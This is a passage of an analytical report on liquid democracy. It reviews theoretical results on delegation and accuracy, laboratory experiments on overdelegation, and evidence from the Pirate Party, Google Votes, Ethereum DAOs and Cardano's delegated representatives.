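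Suppose a town of 10,000 voters is deciding whether to replace its water pipes. People must delegate by Monday, and on Wednesday an engineering firm publishes an audit that is equally likely to be sound or misleading. Half the voters (the "readers") rely on the audit. Their competence is 0.95 if it is sound and 0.45 if it is misleading, an average of 0.70. The other half ignore it and have a competence of 0.60 either way, so on Monday the readers look like the better delegates.

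| | Correct votes if the audit is sound | Correct votes if it is misleading | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 77.5% | 52.5% | almost 1 |
| Each non-reader delegates to a different reader | 95% | 45% | about 0.5 |
| Each reader delegates to a different non-reader | 60% | 60% | almost 1 |

Delegating to readers raises average competence from 0.65 to 0.70 and leaves nobody with more than two votes, but it halves the chance of a correct decision. When the audit is sound, delegation adds correct votes to a majority that was already safe, but when the audit is misleading, it loses enough correct votes to change the result. Spreading votes across many delegates does not prevent this if the same news misleads them all.

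Gilbert and colleagues prove that delegating to a voter with higher average competence can make a large electorate less accurate, and that delegating to voters with lower average competence can make it more accurate. In their first example, every ordinary voter has a competence, or chance of voting correctly, of 0.6, and one other voter has either 1 or 0.4, averaging 0.7. If everyone delegates to that voter, the electorate's chance of being right falls from nearly 1 to 0.7. In the second example, half the voters always have a competence of 0.6, and the other half all have either 0.3 or 1, averaging 0.65. If everyone votes directly, the electorate is right only about half the time, because its average competence falls to 0.45 when the changeable voters are at 0.3. If each changeable voter delegates to a different steady one, the electorate is almost certain to be right.

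Gilbert and colleagues propose three ways to choose delegates more carefully. The most cautious allows delegation only to somebody who is better by a set margin whichever version of the event occurs. Under this rule, nobody in the town could delegate to the other half, which avoids the harm. But the rule would also block the helpful delegations in their second example.

Under a looser rule, voters may choose a delegate who is much better in one case and only slightly worse in the other. Suppose voters require an improvement of at least 0.1 and tolerate a loss of at most 0.05. If a voter chooses at random between a delegate who is better after good news and one who is better after bad news, competence rises on average by at least 0.025 in either case. This rule also prevents cycles, but it can guarantee a good decision only if weights are limited too.

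The last method lets information travel through the network for several rounds, so that voters can find someone better through an intermediary who is no better than they are. It accepts a chain only if, in each of the two cases, at least half of the steps are clear improvements. The person at the end is then better than the original voter in both cases. If there is also a fixed limit on how many people know any one voter, weights stay bounded.

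All three methods require labels showing voters who would be more reliable after each kind of news. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a reputation or certification system might provide these labels, but leave open how it would determine them. After years of sound audits, the readers' track record would look excellent.

The model also fixes delegations before the news arrives. Under standing delegations, the non-readers could still vote on Thursday and restore the result of universal voting. But they would have to do so without knowing whether the audit was misleading, and many of them presumably delegated to avoid following the question at all.

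## What have experiments found?

In theory, a little delegation helps a small group, but a lot hurts it. Two teams have tested whether people delegate too much and whether they choose delegates who know more than they do. Mooers and colleagues told participants that some members were experts and measured how often the others delegated to them. Berinsky and colleagues let people who knew one another choose their own delegates. Mooers and colleagues were doubtful about liquid democracy after their experiments, while Berinsky and colleagues were encouraged, but the two teams' data on accuracy conflict much less than their conclusions do.

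### A prize in one of two boxes

Mooers and colleagues ran their first experiment by video link with 300 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, a computer put a prize in a green box or a purple box and sent every participant a private message that named a colour and gave the probability that the message was right.

The experiment used the two groups from the earlier predictions, one with five members, including one expert, and the other with fifteen, including three experts. Experts' messages were right 70% of the time, and other members' messages were right between 50% and 70% of the time. Each group chose a box by majority vote. Experts had to vote, but other members could delegate to a randomly assigned expert under one rule and abstain under the other. After each round, everyone saw where the prize was and how many votes each box had received,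 and then the computer reassigned the roles. Each session lasted 40 rounds.

The experiment had two versions. In the first, people who delegated or abstained never said which box they would have chosen, so the researchers had to fill in those votes to work out what universal voting would have produced. In the second, the computer cancelled all delegations and abstentions with probability one half, so everyone had to name a box.

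Participants understood the basic idea. They delegated or abstained less often when their message was more reliable, and in the last ten rounds at least 80% of them followed a consistent cut-off, voting only above a certain level of reliability. But they set the cut-off for delegation far too high. The predicted delegation rates were 22% in the smaller group and 16% in the larger one, and participants delegated at two to three and a half times those rates. They abstained about as often as predicted. The pattern was the same in the last ten rounds, so practice didn't correct the excess delegation.

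Only seven of the 90 people who played the delegation game in groups of five always delegated, so the equilibrium in which everyone delegates to the only expert doesn't explain their behaviour. Nor did participants respond sensibly to one another, which would have meant delegating less the more the others delegated.

In a group of five, delegating too often lowers accuracy less than one might expect. With universal voting, the group is right with probability 0.717. If ordinary members delegate whenever their message is less than about 54% reliable, which is the best cut-off, the probability rises to 0.731. With a cut-off of 60%, half of them delegate on average and the probability is 0.718. With a cut-off of 65%, three quarters delegate and it falls to 0.704. Delegating at more than twice the ideal rate therefore loses almost all of the possible gain, but the group does worse than under universal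 voting only if members delegate even more often.

### How often the groups were right

The experiment compared delegation and abstention with universal voting in two versions, each with two group sizes. Groups that could delegate were right less often than groups using universal voting in three of the four comparisons, while groups that could abstain did as well or slightly better in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant. Delegation led to the same decision as universal voting more than 70% of the time, and abstention did so more than 84% of the time, so there were few decisions on which to compare the rules.

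Mooers and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping, a method that simulates new experiments from the data of a real one. They drew participants at random from the original pool, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all, and sorted them into new groups, keeping all of each person's choices. They ran 100,000 simulated experiments with groups of five, each containing 240 decisions, and 100,000 with groups of fifteen, each containing 120. In each experiment, they looked only at the decisions on which the two rules disagreed and checked which rule was right more often.

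Universal voting did better than delegation in about 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and about 67% of those with groups of fifteen. The paper's introduction misreports these shares of experiments as shares of decisions, stating that universal voting was right in more than two thirds of the cases where the two rules led to different decisions. In a typical simulated experiment with groups of five, universal voting was right in about 54% of those cases and delegation in 46%.

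Even that split makes the difference look larger than it is, because it leaves out the decisions on which the rules agreed. Delegation and universal voting disagreed on about a quarter of the 240 decisions, or roughly 61. Of those, universal voting got about 33 right and delegation 28. Five decisions out of 240 is a difference of two percentage points. (Mooers and colleagues give the totals as 130 and 110, which would be correct only if the rules had disagreed every time.)

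Bootstrapping also can't add people to the sample, so the result still depends on who the 30 or 60 participants happened to be. If the two rules were equally accurate, a share of 70% or more in favour of universal voting would turn up by chance about three times in ten. The figure for groups of five is also an average of 85% in the first version, where the researchers had to fill in the missing votes, and 55% in the second, where they had real ones. The box experiment provides strong evidence that people delegate too much, but only weak evidence that this made their decisions worse.

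### Judging moving dots

Mooers and colleagues worried that the box experiment might have encouraged delegation. A participant who reads that her message is 55% reliable and the expert's is 70% will naturally compare the two numbers. If she and the expert were the only people involved, she would be right to delegate. When considering whether to abstain, she would instead compare her message with those of everyone who votes, but the screen didn't show how reliable those were.

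The numbers may also have led some people to vote against their own message. About one vote in ten did so, mostly when the message was barely better than a coin toss. The set-up may have favoured universal voting, because no message was less than 50% reliable.

The 550 participants in the second experiment, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were given no probabilities. They watched 300 dots move across a screen for one second. Most moved at random, but 5% (3% for participants in the largest groups) moved together to the left or right, and participants had to say which. After a long practice phase, they learned how accurate they had been. They then judged another 120 displays, each time choosing between voting and delegating or, under the other rule, between voting and abstaining. They earned money for both their own accuracy and their group's.

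The experts were the fifth of each group who had scored best over the previous 40 displays. They were only slightly more accurate than the others, averaging 63% compared with 58% in groups of 5 and 15, and 59% compared with 55.5% in groups of 125, where the task was harder. Over all 120 displays, 9% of participants in the smaller groups and 12% in the largest were wrong more often than right.

Delegation was again much more common than abstention, more than twice as common in groups of five and 60% more common in groups of fifteen. The paper's regressions imply that people delegated roughly half the time and abstained a little over a quarter. The exact amount of overdelegation can't be determined, because the right amount of delegation depends on what participants believed about everyone's accuracy. Participants' actual accuracy had almost no effect on whether they delegated.

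Groups of five were right about 65% of the time, and groups of 125 were right between 90% and 95% of the time. Delegation did worse than universal voting at every group size. The table gives the bootstrap results for both experiments, again counting only decisions on which the two rules disagreed.

| | Simulated experiments in which universal voting beat delegation | Simulated experiments in which universal voting beat abstention |
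|---|---|---|
| Boxes, groups of 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes, groups of 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots, groups of 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, groups of 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots, groups of 125 | 95% | 48% |

The evidence against delegation is stronger in the dots experiment, partly because that experiment produced more data. Twelve groups of five made 1,440 decisions under the delegation rule, compared with 240 in each version of the box experiment. The typical split for groups of five was again 54 to 46, but the larger sample makes it less likely to be due to chance. The result for groups of 125 is less certain because only one group of that size could delegate.

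Abstention did about as well as universal voting in both experiments, slightly better with the boxes and slightly worse with the small groups judging dots. Mooers and colleagues report that simple majority rule was the most accurate way to combine judgements in an earlier study by the psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues, in which small groups had to decide whether a display contained a signal or only noise. That study didn't include delegation.

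### What participants believed about the experts

At the end of the dot experiment, participants estimated their own accuracy and that of the experts. On average, their estimates of their own accuracy were close to the true figures, at 58% against 59% in the smaller groups and 55% against 56% in the largest. They overestimated the experts' accuracy, putting it at 71% in the smaller groups and 70% in the largest, when the true figures were 63% and 59%. These are rough measurements, based on two questions with a 25-cent bonus for a good answer.

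The estimates did match the accuracy of the people who scored best in the current block of 20 displays. Nobody could have delegated to those people, because the top scorers aren't known until the block is over. The experts were the people who had done best in the past, and a top score is usually partly luck, which doesn't carry over. People can easily make the same mistake about a forecaster who became famous for calling one election correctly.

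Overrating the expert matters in a group this small. Suppose one expert and four ordinary members judge the dots, and each ordinary member is right 58% of the time. If the expert is right 63% of the time, the expert's judgement is worth about 1.6 ordinary ones, so nobody should delegate. At 71%, it would be worth about 2.8, and one member should delegate. Overrating the expert could therefore explain one delegation out of four, but participants delegated about half the time.

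Participants who rated themselves further below the experts were more likely to delegate or abstain. But delegation remained more common than abstention among people with the same beliefs. Overrating the experts also can't explain the results of the box experiment, because participants knew exactly how reliable the experts were.

### Why people delegated so much

Mooers and colleagues consider several other explanations. One is that people may be ashamed to abstain, because it looks like refusing to take a position, while delegating to an expert looks responsible. The box experiment provides evidence against this, since shame should have made people abstain too little, and they abstained about as often as they should. Voting also took no extra effort, so nobody could accuse an abstainer of saving effort at the group's expense. In a similar experiment in 2011, however, Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert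 Tyran found that people abstained too often.

Participants might instead have distrusted the other ordinary members. Someone who thinks too many badly informed people are voting has reason to delegate, to help the experts outvote them, and not to abstain, since that would deny the experts her vote. This would explain both parts of the pattern. But after each round of the box game, participants learned how many of the others had delegated or abstained. Anyone worried about too many badly informed voters should have reacted to that number, and there was very little sign that participants did.

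Mooers and colleagues prefer the explanation that people don't see the harm in too much delegation. They describe two mistakes that could cause this. In the first, which they call a form of "correlation neglect", a member overlooks the independent judgements that the group loses when a few experts collect many of the votes. In the second, "equilibrium neglect", she thinks only about herself and the expert and forgets that other people are voting and delegating too. People are less prone to both mistakes when they can abstain instead of delegating, because abstention never gives anyone more than one vote and makes people wonder who will decide if they don't.

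The best evidence comes from participants whose own messages were nearly as reliable as the experts'. Among those with a reliability of 65% or more, 37% delegated in groups of five, while only 9% abstained. In groups of fifteen, 27% delegated and 13% abstained.

In a group of five, that is a mistake whatever a participant expects the others to do. Even if all the others vote, the right cut-off is only 61%, as explained earlier, and if some of them delegate, she has no more reason to delegate herself. Misjudging how many others would delegate therefore can't fully explain the mistake. These participants seem to have ignored the other members' information, as they would if they had asked only whether the expert knew more than they did.

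That fits either kind of neglect, and we can't tell from the experiments which one is responsible. Mooers and colleagues suggest a test in which each person plays alone. One person would divide votes among computerised experts of known accuracy, and another would choose which of the same experts vote. If people dividing the votes still gave nearly all of them to the best expert, the cause couldn't be a mistake about other players, because there wouldn't be any.

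### Groups of people who knew one another

In both experiments, the system decided who the experts were and which of them received each vote. Supporters of liquid democracy instead expect people to choose delegates using what they know about friends and colleagues. Berinsky and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 168 people in six groups of between 14 and 50. The sessions took place in settings such as classrooms and company workshops, where participants already knew each other at least slightly. Manon Revel and three of her co-authors published initial results at a conference that year.

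Each group worked through four topics, except for one group that did twelve. Each topic had eight yes-or-no questions. In one topic, participants identified the countries of landmarks shown in photographs, and in another they predicted the results of upcoming football matches. Before seeing the questions, participants chose either to answer them or to delegate all eight to a person they named. Delegation was transitive, so if that person also delegated, both votes passed to the next delegate.

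At the end, participants also answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare the two rules using the same people and questions. Participants might hurry through these leftover questions, which would make universal voting look worse than it is. Berinsky and colleagues checked how long participants took and were satisfied with the method. They didn't pay for correct answers.

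Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases (46%). The rate ranged from 32% to 54% between groups. It varied more between topics, from 22% to 80%, so the subject affected whether people delegated.

Votes tended to move towards people who knew more. The researchers estimated each participant's competence on a topic from their eight answers, adjusting for question difficulty. Their fitted curve implies that someone who is right 43% of the time (the average for roughly the weakest sixth) delegates about 60% of the time, compared with about 36% for someone who is right 88% of the time (the average for the strongest sixth). More competent people were also more likely to receive delegations.

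Both tendencies were statistically clear but weak. The correlation between competence and delegating was only −0.17, and many people delegated to somebody who knew less than they did. But each person's competence was judged from only eight answers, and the resulting measurement error probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

Most delegates held few votes. Of those who voted directly, 15% received one extra vote, 6% received two and about 5% received five or more. Each group held one round of delegation per topic, and Berinsky and colleagues found no worrying concentration of votes in 31 of the 32 rounds. The smallest number of people who together held half of the votes was roughly the square root of the group's size, or about seven people in a group of 50. If everyone voted directly, it would be 25.

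In one session, however, a single participant collected more than half of the votes and could have decided the outcome alone. One case in a small study is weak evidence of how often this happens, but at a similar rate, an organisation that votes every week would encounter it fairly soon. Delegation cycles were rare. The researchers found four, each between two people who had delegated to each other, and counted those people as voting directly.

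These patterns match the general model from the previous section, in which a large electorate can delegate safely. Berinsky and colleagues also conclude that delegation made the groups more likely to find the right answer. Their article gives no accuracy figures, and the comparison is in an online appendix. But according to Mooers and colleagues, the improvement over universal voting was not statistically significant.

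### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

| | Boxes | Dots | Groups of acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | 550 | 168 |
| Group size | 5 or 15 | 5, 15 or 125 | 14 to 50 |
| Who chose the delegate | The computer, at random among the experts | The computer, at random among the experts | The person delegating |
| What people knew about competence | Exact probabilities for themselves and the experts | Their own past scores and a general impression | Whatever they knew about one another |
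| Could delegates pass votes on? | No | No | Yes |
| Could people abstain instead? | Yes, under a separate rule | Yes, under a separate rule | No |
| How often people delegated | Two to three and a half times the predicted 16–22% | About half the time | Just under half the time |

People delegated about as often in the groups of acquaintances as they did when judging dots, but their votes were spread among more people. If half of the ordinary members delegate in a group of five with one expert, she has three of the five votes and decides the outcome alone. If half of a group of 30 delegate to different people they trust, about 15 people still vote, most with one or two votes each. The larger group may therefore be unharmed by a rate of delegation that would badly damage the smaller group's decisions.

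Knowledge was also more unequal in the groups of acquaintances. Their weakest members were right 43% of the time on a topic and their strongest 88%, while the experts judging dots were only four or five percentage points better than everyone else. Delegation can help more when the gap is larger. Mooers and colleagues chose settings in which even ideal delegation would add only one or two percentage points, a gain their participants could easily lose.

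Of the three experiments, the box experiment is the best guide to whether people know when to stop delegating. It is the only one with a precise benchmark, and participants don't have to find an expert, so a bad choice of delegate can't explain the failure. It can't show what happens when people choose their own delegates, or when experts' reputations spread the votes more or less evenly than a computer would.

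The study of acquaintances gives better evidence about whom people choose as delegates. But it has no benchmark for the right amount of delegation, so people could have delegated far too much without anyone noticing. It also can't show whether the groups would have done as well if people could skip topics they knew nothing about.

Neither team collected enough data to settle which rule is more accurate. Berinsky and colleagues had 256 group decisions, from 32 rounds of eight questions, and groups of five made 240 in each version of the box game. If two rules disagree on a quarter of 240 decisions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about plus or minus six percentage points. The true margin is wider, because the same people took part in many of the decisions. Mooers and colleagues expected gains of 1% to 3% at best, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain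 or shown one that wasn't there.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted gain in groups of five (from 0.717 to 0.731) at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment would need 5,000 to 10,000 independent decisions, depending on how often the rules disagree. Fewer than 200 would be enough to detect the 14% gain predicted earlier with an expert who is right 90% of the time. Mooers and colleagues decided against such a test, partly because people would dispute how much better informed than everyone else a realistic expert should be.

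## What has happened in organisations that use it?

At Google and on blockchains, people have delegated much less than participants in laboratory experiments did. The records show who voted, who delegated and how many votes each delegate held, but seldom whether a decision was correct, because most of the questions had no agreed correct answer.

Real organisations also differ from the models in how many votes each person gets, what the result is used for, and whether people who have delegated can still step in.

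| | Pirate Party | Google Votes | Ethereum organisations | Cardano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Party policy, as advice | Snacks, logos and other minor matters | Risk limits, software changes and spending | Software changes, a constitution and a treasury |
| Votes before delegation | One per member | One per employee | In proportion to tokens held | In proportion to tokens held |
| Can a delegator still vote on a single issue? | Yes | Yes | Usually only after ending the delegation | Only after registering as a representative |

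### The German Pirate Party

The Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback to find out what its members thought and to prepare proposals for party congresses. If one member proposed subsidies for wind turbines, another could enter a rival proposal for solar fields. A proposal needed a minimum number of supporters to reach a vote and typically a two-thirds majority to pass, but the result was only advice to the party.

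*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's complete voting history from August 2010 to November 2013. The 13,836 registered users cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and made 14,964 delegations. Half of the users voted eight times or fewer, while 54 voted more than a thousand times.

Most voters held no delegations, and only 38 ever held more than 100. At first, members often delegated to each other in small groups, but delegations became more concentrated over time, with more going to "super-voters" who didn't delegate back. In 2012 the magazine Der Spiegel reported that one member, a linguistics professor, had so many delegations that his vote was "like a decree". After a party congress in 2011, members argued about whether super-voters made the platform undemocratic, and many stopped using it.

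A delegate can hold many votes without deciding many results, and Kling and colleagues measured both. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the vote, and everyone except one delegate has voted 100 to 60 in favour. Support is 62.5%, so the proposal fails if the delegate does not vote. If the delegate holds 30 votes, voting yes raises support to 68% and the proposal passes. The delegate therefore has potential power over this result, but exercises it only by voting yes, because the proposal would fail anyway if they voted no.

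Super-voters could often have decided the result of a vote, but they reversed it in only about a third of those cases. If they had voted by tossing a coin, they would have reversed it half the time, because only one of their two possible votes would change the result. Standard formulas for voting power underestimated their potential power because they assume that every level of support is equally likely, while support on this platform was often close to the two thirds needed to pass.

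Kling and colleagues also recounted every vote without the delegations, and 84.9% of the results stayed the same. They describe the recount as a hypothetical direct democracy, but it treats everyone who delegated as abstaining. If those people had voted themselves, more or fewer results might have changed.

Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power wisely, and suggest that public votes and the threat of recall restrained them. The data do show restraint, but that doesn't mean the super-voters made the group's decisions more accurate. In the models, giving an expert extra votes helps the group only when those votes reverse a wrong result, so a delegate who always sides with the majority makes no difference. Gölz and colleagues add that a more even distribution of power might still be desirable, however responsibly the super-voters behaved. Kling and colleagues also see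 no reason to assume that the restraint would last.

Super-voters also approved proposals slightly more often than other voters. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the approval rate is 69% for someone with one vote and 76% for someone with a hundred. Kling and colleagues suspect social pressure, because a "no" from such a voter would almost certainly defeat the proposal and everyone would know who was responsible.

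This may have affected what the party adopted. As members gained experience, they became more critical, and the share of proposals they approved when voting directly fell from about 80% to below 50%. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates cast on members' behalf, approval stayed at about 70%. They call this a stabilising effect, because without it hardly any proposals would eventually have passed. But if the experienced members were right to be critical, delegation was helping bad proposals pass.

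There is some evidence that members delegated to people who paid more attention. The median member who received delegations had voted 64 times, compared with 42 times for members who had delegated. Shared opinions seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegate on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for two members picked at random. Members may have been looking for someone who knew more than they did, or just for a name they recognised.

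### Google Votes

A small group of Google engineers built a voting system on the company's internal social network, using time that Google let them spend on their own projects. They chose food as the main subject because many employees cared about it and a failure would do little damage. *Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) reports that 15,000 employees cast more than 87,000 votes on 370 questions between March 2012 and February 2015. They voted on the burger of the month, frozen yogurt flavours, the logo for a volunteering event, and a few technical matters such as Java coding standards.

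Employees could choose a different delegate for each subject, and delegates could pass votes on. Everyone in the company could see how everyone else voted. This met Hardt and Lopes's proposed requirement that all such systems let people see how their delegates use their votes. When a delegate voted, the system notified the people whose votes the delegate had cast, and anyone who disagreed could vote directly before the poll closed. A delegate who didn't want to trigger these notices could decline the delegations and cast only their own vote.

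Only 3.6% of the votes, about 3,100, were delegated. Most of these came from one event in September 2013, when nearly 4,600 employees in Mountain View cast more than 62,000 votes on which snacks to stock after a food fair. About 2,900 of those votes (4.7%) were delegated, compared with roughly 1% of the votes on everything else. Hardt and Lopes consider 3.6% significant because the idea was new to almost everybody.

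There was too little delegation for votes to become very concentrated. At the end of the period, 355 delegations were in force. Even if one person had held all of them, they would have had less than 8% of the vote in a poll as large as the one at the food fair.

The best example of delegation to a better-informed person comes from the food fair, where a vegan employee advertised his expertise on a vegan mailing list and received 14 delegations. He probably knew more than most people about vegan snacks. But the people who delegated to him presumably shared his diet, so it is hard to say whether they chose him for his knowledge or his tastes. The vote also had no correct outcome beyond choosing snacks that people would enjoy. The company stocked the winning snacks, so these votes took effect directly, unlike the Pirate Party's.

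### Blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, runs a blockchain project by letting people vote on changes, which software can then carry out automatically. Voters hold tradable tokens, and their voting power depends on how many they own. Mooers and colleagues note that several DAOs control billions of dollars.

Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain from 2021 to 2023, covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Hall's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* reports that token holders delegated only about 17% of the voting power, and that delegates voted on only 33% of proposals on average. If large delegates were no more active than small ones, votes cast through delegation would represent less than 6% of all tokens on a typical proposal. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Hall and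 Miyazaki found that more active delegates attract more tokens.

*Who to regulate?*, a study by Born, Gati and colleagues for the European Central Bank, covers four projects in which a delegate controls the voting power until the holder takes it back. A holder who doesn't notice that their delegate has stopped voting therefore loses their say. Inactive delegates are less of a problem in LiquidFeedback, where a delegator can vote directly whenever the delegate fails to.

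These low rates don't rule out overdelegation among the people who do take part. Born and colleagues found that the top voters in the four projects were mostly delegates. At Uniswap, a token exchange, holders had delegated 27% of the voting power, and the top 18 voters held more than half of that, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*. *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) found that a fairly small number of active voters could have changed the result of most votes at Uniswap and three other DAOs. It doesn't show how often those voters worked together to do so.

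Hall points out that even the largest delegates tend to hold a fairly small fraction of all tokens, but a much larger share of the tokens used to vote. A delegate with 2% of all tokens would cast 20% of the votes on a proposal if only a tenth of all tokens were used to vote. Higher turnout would reduce that delegate's power even if nobody took back a delegated vote.

Voting power in these organisations depends on wealth, whereas everyone in the models starts with one vote. In each of the four projects that Born and colleagues studied, the hundred largest holders owned more than 80% of the tokens. The ideal weights depend on competence, so weights based on wealth would match them only by coincidence. Large and small holders may not have a common interest either. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* explains that a large holder can buy enough tokens to swing a vote and profit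 in the short term at everyone else's expense. Such a holder would be what the earlier models call a partisan, but with thousands of votes instead of one.

### How token holders choose a delegate

*Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found that people at Uniswap received more delegations if they had a record of submitting successful proposals. This suggests that token holders looked for skill when choosing delegates, although a proposal can also succeed because it suits the largest holders.

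People with links to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain projects, also received more delegations. Bongaerts and colleagues describe a16z as Uniswap's controlling venture capital firm, and suspect it may be trying to make control look more dispersed than it is. Hall advises a16z's research team and published the summary of the 18 DAOs on the firm's website, and these ties could have influenced the summary's more hopeful conclusions.

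The websites where people choose delegates may add to the concentration. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation (2025)*, Tally, a popular one, lists delegates by voting power by default, so newcomers first see those who already have the most. This resembles the simulations described earlier, in which voters who could see one another's delegations ended up choosing the same person. Hall recommends that such sites use a different order.

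Convenient websites increase participation. In a 2025 talk, Hall estimated that delegation rose by roughly 25% where a DAO offered an easy interface with information about possible delegates. But delegation hasn't mainly brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Although people with fairly small token holdings delegated most often, as supporters would hope, those who had voted more in the past were also more likely to delegate.

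### Cardano's delegated representatives

The Cardano blockchain introduced delegated representatives in September 2024. They vote on software upgrades, about thirty technical and economic settings, changes to a written constitution, and spending from a treasury worth about $235 million in July 2026. Most decisions need the support of at least 67% of the representatives' voting power. Usually a separate committee must also agree that the decision is constitutional, and some decisions need the consent of the operators who run the network. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes the system in detail. Talmon is affiliated with IOG, one of Cardano's founding companies.

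Cardano's voting system is called liquid democracy, but it lacks several features of the rule as this report has defined it. Holders of ada, Cardano's currency, name one representative for all subjects, and the representative can't pass their votes on. Anyone who wants to vote in person has to register as a representative and put down a deposit of 500 ada, about $80 at July 2026 prices. Holders can change representatives at any time without a special fee, but the change takes effect only at the start of the next five-day period. Someone who discovers on the last day of voting that their representative has chosen badly can't switch in time.

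In March 2026, 76,738 holders were delegating 5.8 billion ada, or 15.7% of the ada in circulation. Of the 1,544 registered representatives, 551 were active. The top 10 held 48.7% of the active voting power, the top 20 held 63.6% and the top 50 held 84.8%.

The top 10 could therefore block any proposal that needs 67%, but couldn't pass one by themselves. Talmon and Elem don't report how often large representatives have changed a result, so the figures show only potential power. They say that many representatives vote infrequently or approve proposals without studying them closely, which would make the share of power held by experts smaller than the share held by representatives.

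On Cardano, an active representative's missed vote counts as a "no" unless they formally abstain. A representative who casts no vote for about 100 days becomes inactive, and the count then excludes all the ada (Cardano's currency) delegated to them. This stops absent representatives from blocking proposals indefinitely, but it also lowers the amount of support a proposal needs. With 15.7% of all ada active, the support of about 10.5% of all ada is enough to reach the 67% threshold.

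Recall is supposed to keep representatives accountable, but holders seldom use it. Talmon and Elem found that 94% of 220,784 holders who delegated between September 2024 and August 2025 never switched to another representative. (This count and the one for March 2026 come from different datasets, so the difference between them doesn't mean that most holders left.) Talmon and Elem attribute the lack of switching to inertia, which is plausible, but the 94% includes people who delegated shortly before the period ended and people who were satisfied. A better measure would be how many holders stayed with a representative who had stopped voting.

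### Would paying delegates make them better informed?

Cardano's representatives receive no direct pay. Talmon and Elem worry that this leaves the role to people who hold a lot of its currency or have an outside reason to serve, such as working for a company with an interest in Cardano. Paying representatives could give voters more candidates to choose from, but the payment would also have to encourage representatives to study proposals and vote for what they believe.

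In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026), Beccuti and Schneider analyse this problem for the Cardano Foundation, where they both work. In their model, a proposal is either good or bad, and each representative decides how much effort to put into finding out which. More effort makes representatives more competent and attracts more votes. Representatives care only about their pay and how much effort they make. Nobody can check afterwards whether the proposal was good, so their pay can depend on their effort and on who won the vote, but not on who was right.

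The first result is that if one option is favoured beforehand, no payment rule can make honest voting strictly the best choice in every case. Suppose a proposal has a 30% chance of being good. Ana has studied it and judges correctly 80% of the time. The other representatives have done less work and judge correctly 60% of the time. If one of them finds evidence for the proposal, the chance that it is good rises only to 39%, so if they are honest, they all vote no whatever they find.

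Ana's evidence is stronger. The chance that the proposal is good rises to 63% if her evidence favours it, in which case she should vote yes, and falls to 10% if it doesn't, in which case she should vote no. But the others vote no in both cases, so her evidence doesn't change her expected pay for either vote. Honesty would be strictly best only if voting yes paid more when her evidence is favourable and voting no paid more when it isn't, which is impossible when the expected payments are the same in both cases. A payment rule can at most pay the same for either vote, which gives her no reason either to lie or to be honest.

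The difficulty arises when one representative is well informed and the others know too little for their evidence to affect their votes. If everyone makes the same effort, payment can encourage honesty under a different rule. This rule divides the reward among the representatives on the winning side, in proportion to their voting weight, but only if that side includes more than half of the representatives. Without that condition, a representative with 60% of the voting weight could outvote all the others alone and take the whole reward.

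Beccuti and Schneider compare this with dividing the money by voting weight, however people vote. In an example with three representatives and two equally likely options, the simpler rule leads each representative to put in enough effort to judge correctly with probability 0.767, if they vote honestly. The group is then right with probability 0.862. Rewarding only the winners can raise these probabilities to 0.817 for each representative and 0.912 for the group, for the same total payment.

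The same rule also allows worse equilibria. If everybody expects the others to vote yes, voting yes is the only way to be paid, whatever the evidence. The representatives also have a reason to prefer an equilibrium with less effort, because their average pay is the same. In the example, each is left with 0.133 after the cost of effort in the less accurate equilibrium and 0.083 in the more accurate one. Beccuti and Schneider prove that the better outcome is possible, but not that representatives would reach it.

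Another problem with a fixed budget is that each representative learns less as their number grows, if they all make the same effort, because they won't spend more on effort in total than they receive. With the budget from the example and 551 representatives, as many as were active on Cardano in March 2026, the group would be right with probability 0.54 at most. In Condorcet's result, by contrast, adding voters helps because their competence stays the same. Paying fewer representatives more could avoid the problem, but it would also make the group depend on them.

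Beccuti and Schneider outline how Cardano could try the rule in a voluntary vote held alongside a real one. Representatives' votes on Cardano are currently public while voting is open, so someone who wanted the reward could wait to see which side was ahead and vote with it. The trial would keep votes secret until the deadline, then publish them so that holders could check what their representatives had done.

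The organisers would also have to know who the representatives are. Someone with 60% of the weight in a committee of three could register under three names, turning it into a committee of five where they controlled most of the votes and most of the members. Beccuti and Schneider suggest starting with a fixed committee and checking first that no one controls more than one seat.
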